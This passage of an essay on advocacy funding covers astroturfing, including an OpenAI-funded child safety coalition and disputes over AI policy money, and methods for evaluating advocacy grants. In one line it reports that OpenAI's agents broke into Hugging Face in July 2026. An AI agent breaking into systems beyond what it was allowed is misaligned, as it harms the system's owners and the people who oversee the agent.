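Public filings are out of date and incomplete. The New Venture Fund signed its 2024 tax return in November 2025, so a grant from January 2024 could have gone undisclosed for almost two years. That return names only five of the 109 contractors that earned more than $100,000. The British accounts of Effective Ventures report grants to 224 individuals without naming them. American groups with less than $50,000 in revenue don't have to file a full return, and churches don't have to file at all.

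Even accurate figures can mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Charities often record a grant lasting several years as revenue in the year the funder promises it, so the group may have been spending an earlier grant, though it may also have lost a funder. Effective Ventures in Britain lists a £4.9 million grant to Giving What We Can UK, which took over a project that Effective Ventures used to host. Most of that grant was probably the project's own money, transferred when it moved.

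Lists of grants leave out some support, such as borrowed staff. If the plumbers' union lends the lead-pipe coalition an organizer for six months, her work may help the bill more than any of the money in the table.

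## Disclosing the funder and answering accusations of astroturfing

A reporter who traces a coalition's money to one foundation or company may accuse the coalition of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organized by a concealed sponsor as the spontaneous action of citizens or independent groups. The word plays on a brand of artificial grass. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) traces it to Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, who in 1985 received many letters opposing a tax increase on alcohol and dismissed them as "generated mail." It isn't clear whether the alcohol lobby wrote and mailed the letters itself or drafted them for citizens who may well have agreed with what they signed.

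### Four questions to ask about a funded coalition

Getting most of its money from one source does not make a coalition false. Atlantic Philanthropies paid for more than half of Health Care for America Now, but Atlantic's president boasted about the grant, and the unions in the coalition had members of their own. Four questions help to separate a funded coalition from a false one:

1. Who set the demands?
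2. Did the members, and the people they lobbied, know who was paying?
3. Can a member object in public, or leave?
4. Would anyone still support the cause if the money stopped?

The answers are usually a matter of degree, but concealment is the most important factor. Suppose a company that makes plastic pipes secretly funds the pediatricians' network in the lead-pipe coalition. All four hundred doctors may be real and the bill may be good, but legislators would still be wrong about whom they were hearing from. If the network named the company in its letters, legislators could decide for themselves how much to discount the doctors' advice.

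Hidden sponsorship can work as long as nobody notices. According to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*, Charles Cho of ESSEC Business School and his colleagues built imitation astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Those who used the astroturf sites became more uncertain about the causes of global warming. The result helps explain why sponsors hide their funding, although students who have just read one website are a poor guide to how a legislator would react.

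Being exposed for astroturfing harms the group involved. Lock and Seele used short written scenarios to compare astroturfing with grassroots lobbying. Participants saw the astroturfing organization as barely trustworthy or authentic, and even less so if they thought the practice was common. Reactions to a written scenario can't show how long such distrust lasts. Edward Walker and Andrew Le argue in *Poisoning the Well* that the distrust can also spread to uninvolved advocacy groups. Legislators might then be less willing to believe a tenants' league that has never taken corporate money.

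### Pew and campaign finance reform

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large grantmaker in Philadelphia, spent about $40 million on campaign finance reform in the decade up to 2004. In 2002 Congress passed the McCain-Feingold law, which banned unlimited gifts to the national political parties. In 2005 the New York Post writer Ryan Sager published remarks that Sean Treglia, a former Pew program officer, had made at a conference. Treglia said that Pew wanted members of Congress to believe a mass movement was demanding reform, and that the effort would have been worthless if Congress had seen it as Pew's. Pew's president, Rebecca Rimel, denied that the organization had hidden its grants.

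Common Cause, a membership group, had campaigned against big money in politics since the 1970s, and Senators McCain and Feingold introduced their first campaign finance bill in 1995, so Pew did not create the demand for reform. The groups that took Pew's money had their own boards and could have refused it. Treglia may also have exaggerated his own cleverness after the victory.

His remarks are still damaging on the question of who knew about the funding. Pew listed its grants publicly, so a reporter could find them. But a senator who heard from a business group and a religious group in the same week might not have known that the same donor supported both. Publishing a grant in an annual report is weak disclosure if the campaign depends on legislators not knowing about the grant.

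### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition grew out of a California dispute over chatbots and children. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group's founder then filed a ballot initiative to restore the bill's protections, and OpenAI responded with a competing one, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they had merged the two initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). Anyone following the issue closely could therefore have known that OpenAI backed the measure.

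The San Francisco Standard later revealed how OpenAI had recruited other supporters, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) relays the main details. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on January 8, and the company pledged $10 million to promote the measure. February outreach emails to child safety groups listed "Common Sense" as the initiative's sponsor. OpenAI's name appeared only in legally required fine print on an attached flyer. By March the campaign was asking groups to endorse general principles instead of a ballot measure, and the fine print had disappeared.

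Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and is openly hostile to OpenAI. But Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, which draws on the same investigation, also reports that neither the outreach nor the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI. The Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI.

The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organizations. Two resigned after they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard about it when the Standard called. Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay learned of it beforehand and declined to join. Futurism's headline, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, is somewhat misleading because the article describes requests for endorsements, not grants to the nonprofits.

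*Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, a French account of the affair, reports that coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied in a joint statement that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety. They may have been sincere, but that doesn't explain why the emails left out OpenAI's name.

The coalition's demands closely resembled a deal OpenAI and Common Sense Media had already made, and the organizers asked other groups only to endorse them. Members could leave, and two did. Many people who cared about child safety without OpenAI's money opposed the company's plan. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in a March letter that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative because it was too narrow and limited families' ability to sue. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety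 advocates* reports similar criticism.

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing." That seems right, even though most of the members were real organizations and the Standard found the principles fairly uncontroversial. Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a leading role in World, a company that offers age verification. The groups should have had the chance to consider this before they signed, though it doesn't prove that his role there was why he wanted the law. OpenAI later lobbied in the ordinary way, writing to Newsom under its own name about another California bill, SB 1119.

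### Charges against AI safety groups

Critics have made similar accusations against groups that take money from Coefficient Giving. In October 2023, Politico reported that Coefficient Giving funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The funding was public, and both organizations denied steering the fellows' work. The fellows did not claim to be a citizens' movement, so this wasn't astroturfing, but legislators should still know who pays their advisers.

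In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy," meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law his company had supported exempted smaller developers from its main requirements. Anthropic may still gain from regulation, but it lobbied for the law under its own name.

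In spring 2026 Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, made a much broader charge. *The $43 Billion Machine* accuses Coefficient Giving, the people behind Anthropic and other rich donors of running a political machine through front groups and fiscal sponsors. The $43 billion combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion in pledges, but it doesn't measure political spending. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and they could spend their share of the pledges on non-political causes such as malaria nets.

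The claim that 99.8 percent of the money went to Democrats is also unreliable. The report's summary applies this figure to $611 million in political giving by the whole network, but Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective*, applies it only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Such different sets of donations are unlikely to give the same percentage. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that the Bull Moose Project itself shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a group to which President Trump gave $1 million.

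The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a more specific accusation against Humans First, which describes itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in California and that its website does not mention them. The center, a research and advocacy organization, has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier quotes no reply from either organization.

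If this is accurate, Humans First should name its founders. But The Dossier does not show that any of Coefficient Giving's money went to Humans First, only that it went to the founders' employer. It also acknowledges that the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may have come to distrust AI on their own. Both men and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, signed a declaration that came out of meetings linked to the movement. The cause clearly has supporters who don't need a grant. Humans First may have had few such supporters at the start, since The Dossier says its early Instagram account featured almost nobody except staff of allied organizations.

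Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* raises similar questions about Irreplaceable, a protest group that launched in August 2026. The group pays organizers $2,000 a week to help coordinate walkouts planned for October at more than 100 colleges, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. This isn't proof of astroturfing, since unions pay organizers too. But Irreplaceable doesn't name its donors on its public pages, and students might want to know who is paying the organizers who recruit them.

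The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* offers weaker evidence. It alleges that people connected to effective altruism coordinated calls for a slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. One of its main examples is an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, which two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize. Much of the case rests on people's old jobs, forum accounts and political donations. The Stanford Review could trace Encode's funders because Encode publishes them, and a grant to Encode can't easily explain why 1,300 people asked the government to slow down their own employers. The article also undercuts the Bull Moose Project's picture of partisan giving, since it ranks Anthropic first among the 2025–26 campaign contributors of Jay Obernolte, a Republican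 congressman.

OpenAI had already tried to learn through the courts who was funding its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It asked about their funding and also asked Encode for its communications about the California law that Anthropic had supported. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism, partly because Encode had filed a brief on his side. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking his money.

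A company may reasonably suspect that a rival is paying its critics, but a small nonprofit has to hire a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and its other donors may worry that their names will become public. Encode's general counsel publicly described OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025. Three months later, OpenAI's lawyers formed the committee behind the child safety coalition.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

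Two networks are spending heavily on AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. It has attacked candidates who favor regulating AI. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) often called Public First, backs candidates from both parties who want stronger safeguards. People often contrast the first group's disclosed donors with the second's undisclosed ones, but each network includes both kinds of organization. Pixel Envy and The Stanford Review give these donors:

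| Organization | Must it publish its donors? | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a super PAC | Yes | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit partner | No | Few details beyond its link to Leading the Future |
| Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) | No | Anthropic, which gave $20 million |
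| Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC | Yes | Mostly Public First Action |

A filing by Jobs and Democracy PAC can list Public First Action as the donor without showing where that group got the money. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it. The group hoped to raise at least $50 million, and its other donors can stay anonymous.

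The super PAC Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy. Tech Oversight Project (2026), which urges candidates to refuse the PAC's support, wrote in April that the PAC had received over $50 million, so the larger figure may include pledges. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes OpenAI's attempt to distance itself from the group. The money given in Brockman's name did not come from the company, but voters can see that Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, is a major donor.

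Build American AI's activities look more like astroturfing. Its marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about Chinese AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the campaign because the agency tried to recruit her. Obsolete reports that a contractor for Build American AI used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that posed as opponents in the AI debate, one of which posted violent messages against AI.

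Federal records also list the employers of individual donors. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI workers' political donations revealed a split inside the company and aligned with Anthropic's side. A list of corporate and executive donors would not have shown this.

The elections take place on November 3, 2026, so it is too early to judge what either network achieved. Voters also won't see all the donors before the election, because super PACs' last regular reports before then cover gifts only through October 14, and super PACs don't have to report later gifts until December.

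### Disclosure rules and what they cost

Disclosure can hurt donors and members. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state. Members whose names had become public elsewhere had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep its list private. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, which the state was supposed to keep confidential. Civil rights groups and conservative groups had both opposed the rule.

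A controversial name can also drive allies away, as Arabella's did with the Gates Foundation. A Republican legislator might agree with an AI safety group but avoid it because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, gives to Democrats. These harms are real, but they affect a parent who gives $50 differently from a foundation that pays for most of a campaign and helps write its demands. A coalition can keep the parent's name private and still disclose the foundation's.

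The lead-pipe coalition could name every donor that provides more than 10 percent of its shared budget, and anyone who was paid to help write its demands. It would put the names on its home page, in its first email to a prospective member and in its letters to legislators. It might write, "The Smith Foundation pays for 60 percent of our work and helped draft our principles." The coalition would also list members that receive money from the same foundation, and ask its fiscal sponsor and any intermediary to agree to the rule before accepting a grant. It would keep the names of small donors and the parents' group's volunteers private.

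Members need enough time to act on what they learn. The coordinator could give each group two weeks to read the demands and consult its board before using the group's name, and remove the name within a day if the group leaves. A group that dislikes one clause should be able to say so publicly and stay in the coalition. If a new donor crosses the 10 percent threshold, the coordinator should tell the members before the next letter goes out.

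Some groups will decline to join once they know who is paying. The coalition will be smaller, but the groups that remain won't first hear about the donor from a reporter.

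## Judging whether advocacy grants worked

Suppose the lead-pipe bill passes in the fifth year of the foundation's grants. The law center thinks its report won over the committee chair, the union credits its lobbyist, and the mayors point to the state aid they asked for and got. All of them will soon apply for more money. The trustees have spent $10 million and want to know whether the law would have passed without it.

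### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

An advocacy funder usually has one legislature to study, and dozens of groups, officials and companies may have influenced its vote. This makes it hard to test a grant the way a researcher can test a job-training class, by holding a lottery among the applicants and later comparing the wages of winners and losers.

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes further difficulties. Opponents adapt, so a tactic that wins once may not win again. Phone calls to Congress lost most of their effect once everybody was organizing them. A cause can also make no progress for decades and then succeed suddenly. The advocates who could explain a victory to the funder have strong reasons to exaggerate their part in it.

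Teles and Schmitt compare the two big campaigns of 2010. Supporters of both had prepared for years, but Congress passed health insurance reform and let the emissions bill die. The difference, they write, may have been mainly "dumb luck." That overstates the role of luck a little, because anyone could have checked how few organized supporters the emissions campaign had in the undecided states well before the Senate gave up on the bill. But two cases aren't enough to rule luck out. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. An advocate needs a bullet ready when the right chamber comes up, but someone who sees a single success can't easily tell whether it came from good preparation or luck.

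### Judging organizations over time

Teles and Schmitt want funders to support many groups and strategies, and to judge the grants together over the longest period they can. The evaluation should continue after a law passes, because later legislatures can undo it bit by bit. They also want funders to evaluate organizations instead of campaigns. A program officer would ask whether a group adapts when its plan fails, and whether legislators and other advocates listen to it. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who works from incomplete reports and unreliable informants and can learn even from lies.

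Simple arithmetic supports judging grants together. If a foundation makes ten grants, each with an independent 10 percent chance of changing a law, it has a 35 percent chance of changing no laws, so a funder can't conclude much from ten failures. With thirty such grants, that chance falls to about 4 percent. Grants aimed at the same legislature aren't independent, though, since one election can cause them all to fail.

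The proposal's weak point is the evaluator, because a program officer who knows a group well enough to judge it may also be too fond of it to be fair. Relying on reputation is risky too, because people at the capitol probably know a law center's director much better than a tenants' organizer. A funder who asks them whom they trust may end up with a narrower coalition.

Professional evaluators responded in Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field already had better tools than Teles and Schmitt's article implied. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Teles and Schmitt replied that one popular planning tool let evaluators choose from 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts. They argued that anyone choosing from such a list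 is using judgment and should admit it.

Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation, an education funder, disagreed more strongly. They wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that they had evaluated scores of advocacy grantees using evidence that outsiders could verify. They thought ordinary evaluation methods worked well in nearly all of these cases.

### Interim measures

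Under the Walton method, the grantee writes down what it will do and what should change as a result before the grant starts. For each measure, it specifies who will change what, when, by how much, and how anyone will know. In the lead-pipe campaign, the pediatricians' network might promise that by March, hearing transcripts will show that six of the committee's eleven members have spoken in favor of a deadline. Grantees can amend their measures when circumstances change.

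Walton's main example is the New Teacher Project, a nonprofit that published a report in 2009 on how schools rate teachers. The education secretary, Arne Duncan, soon cited it in a speech, which Walton's staff took as clear evidence of impact. The speech shows that the report reached Duncan, but he may have cited it because he already agreed with it, and a speech doesn't itself change policy. For a later report, Walton counted media coverage and downloads. Teles told Firetail that counts like these can become "vanity metrics," which groups try to raise because funders are watching.

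Interim measures can also affect who gets funded. A law center can easily count its reports and briefings, but a church federation may have trouble quantifying a pastor's long friendship with a state senator. A funder can reduce this problem by measuring what people outside the coalition do, such as how legislators vote or whether the water companies change their position.

Even a real gain can mislead a foundation about its progress. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small early law may satisfy politicians, exhaust the advocates and alert the other side. If the legislature pays for a pilot program in three towns, for example, that doesn't necessarily bring a statewide law closer.

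Funders can also assess a campaign before paying for it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a checklist of nine conditions, including good timing and effective champions. The checklist can keep a program officer from overlooking something obvious, but it can't show how much each condition matters in a particular state.

### Contribution analysis

After a law has passed or failed, evaluators often use contribution analysis, a method that the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed. They use it to judge whether an actor helped cause a result, without attributing a share of the result to that actor. They write out each step by which the grant was supposed to work, collect evidence for each one, look for other explanations, and then revise their account.

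The pediatricians might claim that they changed the committee chair's mind. For that to be true, they must have met the chair, the chair's position must have moved afterward, and the move must have affected the bill. The evaluator would check calendars and drafts, and would interview the chair's staff and the water companies' lobbyists, who have no reason to exaggerate the doctors' influence. She would also look for other causes, such as a newspaper investigation published the same month. She might conclude that the doctors probably helped and that the newspaper mattered more.

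The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *No Royal Road* advises evaluators to focus less on how much each actor contributed and more on how different kinds of actors combined. This suits coalitions, because no member's contribution might have been enough alone. In a campaign for a policy deadline, for example, doctors may have made the deadline respectable while mayors made it affordable.

### Process tracing and the 2009 tobacco law

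Process tracing tests one causal claim more strictly by asking what evidence should exist if the claim is true, and whether the same evidence could exist if it is false. Researchers commonly use four tests, which they owe to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera:

| Test | Finding the evidence | Not finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Supports the claim slightly | Weakens it slightly |
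| Hoop | Keeps the claim alive | Rejects it |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supports the claim | Weakens it slightly |
| Doubly decisive | Supports the claim and rejects its rivals | Rejects the claim |

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco. A review commissioned by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which Open Philanthropy quotes, traces that law partly to research the foundation had funded. John Slade, a doctor in New Jersey, searched court documents, patents and papers by tobacco company scientists for evidence that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. In August 1996 the FDA published a rule that treated nicotine as a drug.

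If Slade's work influenced the rule, it must have reached the FDA before the agency finished writing the rule. The claim passes this hoop test because the FDA cited his commentary in support of the rule. But the FDA began its investigation in 1994, so soon after the foundation's first research grants that the research probably doesn't explain why the agency started. The FDA's commentary also cited six studies from the foundation's program, but this is weak, straw-in-the-wind evidence, since an agency defending a rule will cite most of what supports it.

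A memo in which an FDA lawyer changed her mind after reading Slade could be smoking-gun evidence that the research influenced the agency. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found little testimony from inside government about the research's effect. That weakens the claim of influence only slightly, because few officials write such memos and the reviewer relied mainly on the foundation's own sources.

The path from the rule to the law is less direct. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule because Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. In 2009 Congress gave the agency that authority and ordered it to reissue most of the 1996 rule, which is good evidence that the rule shaped the law. However, the claim that Slade's legal argument was the basis of the law fails a hoop test. If it were true, we would expect Congress to have regulated cigarettes as drugs, but it created a separate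 category for tobacco products.

The law also had other causes. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported it. The House had passed a similar bill in 2008, but the Bush administration opposed it, and the next president had cosponsored the Senate version. The research probably helped the FDA write a rule that Congress later reused. But this evidence doesn't show that the law would have failed without the research, and process tracing can't put a percentage on how much the research helped.

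### Comparing states: ASSIST

Evaluators can compare results when a campaign runs in some places but not others. The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study, or ASSIST, was a federal program that overlapped with SmokeLess States. From 1991 to 1999, the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society paid health departments in 17 states to build coalitions and press for higher cigarette taxes, smoke-free places, and limits on advertising and on sales to minors. The program cost $128 million, according to the National Cancer Institute's *American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) Evaluation*.

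Each state adapted the program, so the evaluators had no simple dose to measure. Stillman and Schmitt, in *The ASSIST Evaluation Project*, describe the strength-of-tobacco-control index they used instead. (This is Carol Schmitt, not Mark.) The index has three parts:

- resources, meaning the money and staff a state devoted to tobacco control
- capacity, meaning its agencies and local coalitions and how well they were connected
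- efforts, meaning the work it did on policy and on individual smokers

A second index scored the policies that resulted, including cigarette prices, smoke-free workplaces and the strength of state laws. The evaluators compared these scores with cigarette sales and with large surveys of smokers from 1992–93 and 1998–99.

The evaluators had originally planned a simpler comparison, between smoking in the 17 states and smoking everywhere else. But other states copied the program within a few years, and nobody tried to stop them, since the aim was to reduce smoking. By 1994 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was supporting programs in all the other states, and SmokeLess States was spreading too. By the middle of ASSIST, every state had a tobacco program.

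The smoking rate in the ASSIST states fell by roughly 3 points during the program. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that this drop was a little over half a point larger than in the other states. Because the other states had programs of their own, the difference may understate ASSIST's effect compared with having no program.

The choice of states could bias the result in either direction. Thirty-five states applied, 23 qualified, and the institute had money for 17. As with SmokeLess States, the strongest applicants may have been ready to improve anyway, but the institute also tried to include some that would have struggled without help. But the two groups started with similar smoking rates, 25.2 percent in the ASSIST states and 24.4 percent in the others.

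With only 50 states and the District of Columbia to compare, one unusual place can change a finding. In Stillman and Schmitt's *The ASSIST Evaluation*, states with higher policy scores had significantly less smoking only when the evaluators left out the District. States with greater capacity had lower cigarette sales, but the evaluators measured capacity once, at the end, so a state could have had a strong health department and few smokers all along. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* notes that researchers repeated the index in 2002, 2004 and 2006, so later studies can at least look at changes.

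The evaluators also had no measure of the tobacco industry's opposition. Tobacco companies began planning against ASSIST in 1989, as soon as the institute announced it, and spent about $47 billion on marketing during the program.

Estimates of ASSIST's national effect differ by a factor of four. When the results came out, the Lawrence Journal-World reported that the program would have cut the number of American smokers by about 278,700 if every state had taken part. The National Cancer Institute's figure is 1,213,000, which is about what you get by applying the half-point difference in smoking rates to the country's roughly 200 million adults. The smaller figure seems to come from applying the same fraction to the country's roughly 46 million smokers, which would be a mistake.

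A foundation could design a better comparison for a campaign that runs in many cities. If forty cities want an organizer to work on lead-pipe ordinances and the foundation can pay for twenty, it could choose the twenty by lottery and collect data on all forty before the work begins. Some cities would still copy their neighbors, so the foundation should also record when each city started its own campaign.

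### What did the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation buy?

For the review the foundation commissioned, its longtime grantee Frank Chaloupka also estimated how many lives the tobacco policies of 1993 to 2009 had saved. He calculated that higher taxes and prices, smoking bans and other policy changes had averted more than 60,000 deaths by 2010 and would avert 2.1 million by 2063 if the policies continued. The foundation had spent nearly $700 million.

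The reviewers declined to say what share of this belonged to the foundation. The cost per death depends almost entirely on that share:

| Foundation's assumed share | Cost per death averted by 2010 | Cost per death averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $12,000 | $330 |
| 10 percent | $117,000 | $3,300 |
| 1 percent | $1.2 million | $33,000 |

A foundation could use this table to call its tobacco work either a triumph or a disappointment without contradicting the review. The first row is certainly wrong, because cigarette consumption per person fell by half between 1960 and 2000, and much of that drop came before the foundation made its first tobacco grant. States, federal agencies and health charities were working for the same policies, some of which would have passed without the foundation.

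The calculation leaves out what everyone else spent, including volunteers' time. It also omits illness and the cost of higher taxes to people who kept smoking. It compares the foundation's whole tobacco budget with the effects of policy changes, although some of the money went to helping people quit. It counts a dollar from 1993 the same as a dollar from 2009. Because the result is an average for the whole program, a funder can't use it to estimate what another $10 million would have achieved.

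Credit for a policy win can't always be divided into shares. If the lead-pipe bill needed both the union's lobbying and the law center's draft to pass, each group could truthfully claim the whole result, and their shares would add up to 200 percent. A funder can avoid this problem by asking how much a grant raised the chance of success, or how much sooner the law passed because of it.

### Estimating the value of AI safety policy grants

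An estimate for an AI safety policy grant needs a further guess, because the harm the grant is meant to prevent may never happen. Suppose a $2 million grant has a 2 percent chance of deciding whether a law passes, and the law would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000. The grant would then avert two deaths on average, at $1 million each. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether the cost per death averted is $10,000, which would be true if both probabilities are ten times too low, or $100 million, which would be true if both are ten times too high.

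Chaloupka could work from data on real smokers, but if no AI disaster happens, nobody may ever learn whether an AI safety law prevented one. A funder can check the earlier steps, such as whether the law passed and whether companies changed anything to comply. But a company that complies may already have been doing what the law requires.

Rough estimates are much more useful for comparing similar grants than for choosing between, say, an AI law and a public health campaign. If two groups are working for the same law, its value is the same for both, so the funder only has to judge which group is likely to add more to the law's chance of passing per dollar.

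### Acting without knowing the share

A funder often needs to know only whether its share of the credit was probably above some minimum. If the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation would pay $1 million to avert a death, its tobacco work was worth the money as long as it was responsible for at least about 1.2 percent of the deaths averted by 2010. If it would pay only $100,000, the minimum rises to about 12 percent. People who can't agree on the exact share may still agree that it was more than 1 percent.

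The same method works before a grant begins. The trustees can estimate what chance the lead-pipe campaign would need to have of succeeding because of their money to justify spending $10 million, and write down whether they believe the chance is that high. Paul Brest warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012 that even experts are overconfident in their judgments about unlikely outcomes. A written forecast won't cure this, but after thirty grants the trustees can see whether the campaigns they called 20 percent likely to win did so about a fifth of the time. Having the forecast on paper also makes it harder to decide afterward that a failed campaign was obviously hopeless.

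When a campaign stalls, a funder can continue with partial support. After years of work on California's schools, the Hewlett Foundation concluded that it couldn't make significant gains until the state fixed deeper problems in its government. It kept funding a group of organizations to do research and advocacy and to be ready for the next opportunity. Decisions about whether to keep funding can affect a whole field, as happened in nuclear security when the MacArthur Foundation left after an evaluation.

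The funder should also be careful about rewarding groups for claiming credit. If the lead-pipe groups think their next grants depend on who gets credit for passing the bill, the law center has a reason to hold its own press conference and keep its best contacts to itself. The foundation could instead ask each group which other members it couldn't have done without, and what mistakes it made. Some answers will be polite and useless, but if four groups independently name the tenants' organizer, the foundation has evidence of the organizer's importance that a count of reports and meetings would probably have missed.

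## Leaving a field: MacArthur's exit from nuclear security and foundations that spend down

Since the 1980s, the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago had funded groups working to reduce the danger of nuclear war. In February 2021 it told its grantees in the field that their grants would end in 2023. It left the whole field after concluding that it would miss one goal it had set in 2015.

### From a whole field to one goal

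MacArthur set up its peace and security program in 1984 under Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science. Since then it has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth roughly $550 million, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Recipients included academics, journalists and activists. In 1987 a grant enabled American scientists to take joint measurements aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. The foundation credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn-Lugar program, under which the United States helped dismantle Soviet weapons after 1991.

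Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014 and found 18 programs on its website. She replaced many of them with a few "Big Bets," which were large, time-limited programs, as Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* recounts. The nuclear program's new goal was to end production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, and to eliminate the world's stockpiles. MacArthur wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

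In 2015 the plan was ambitious but not absurd. Summits held between 2010 and 2016 led many countries to reduce or give up their nuclear material. But the agreement needed the consent of governments with nuclear weapons, which no grantee could deliver. Then Donald Trump won the 2016 election after promising to leave some of the agreements the plan relied on.

In 2017 MacArthur's board voted to put more money into defending the existing treaties. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports that the foundation did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes. Its grantees were increasingly trying to stop things from getting worse, while the foundation still judged the program by its progress toward a global agreement.

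### "No line of sight"

Gienapp and her colleagues at ORS Impact, the firm MacArthur hired to evaluate the program, counted 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organizations between October 2014 and June 2020. Grantees had helped bring about the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and a decision to fund research on submarine fuel that can't be used in bombs. They had also kept experts and officials from rival countries talking. The evaluators called much of this progress "palliative," meaning it slowed a decline.

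Meanwhile the United States had withdrawn from three major agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal, and talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material had stalled. Gienapp and colleagues found no clear path from the grants to the 2025 or 2030 goals, but they did not rule out that a better political climate and a revised strategy could create one.

The evaluation covered the strategy, and the MacArthur Foundation warns in its summary that applying the findings more broadly "is a misuse of this report." The foundation says the evaluation was one of several things its board considered. The summary also lists opportunities for further work, including support for diplomacy and alternatives to deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear war.

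In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who oversaw the program, nevertheless gave the missing line of sight as MacArthur's reason for leaving. She added that the Big Bets were always meant to end. Chang and her colleagues Kalionzes and Schlater called it a hard decision. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation has to end programs to "change with the times" and fund a more diverse set of grantees.

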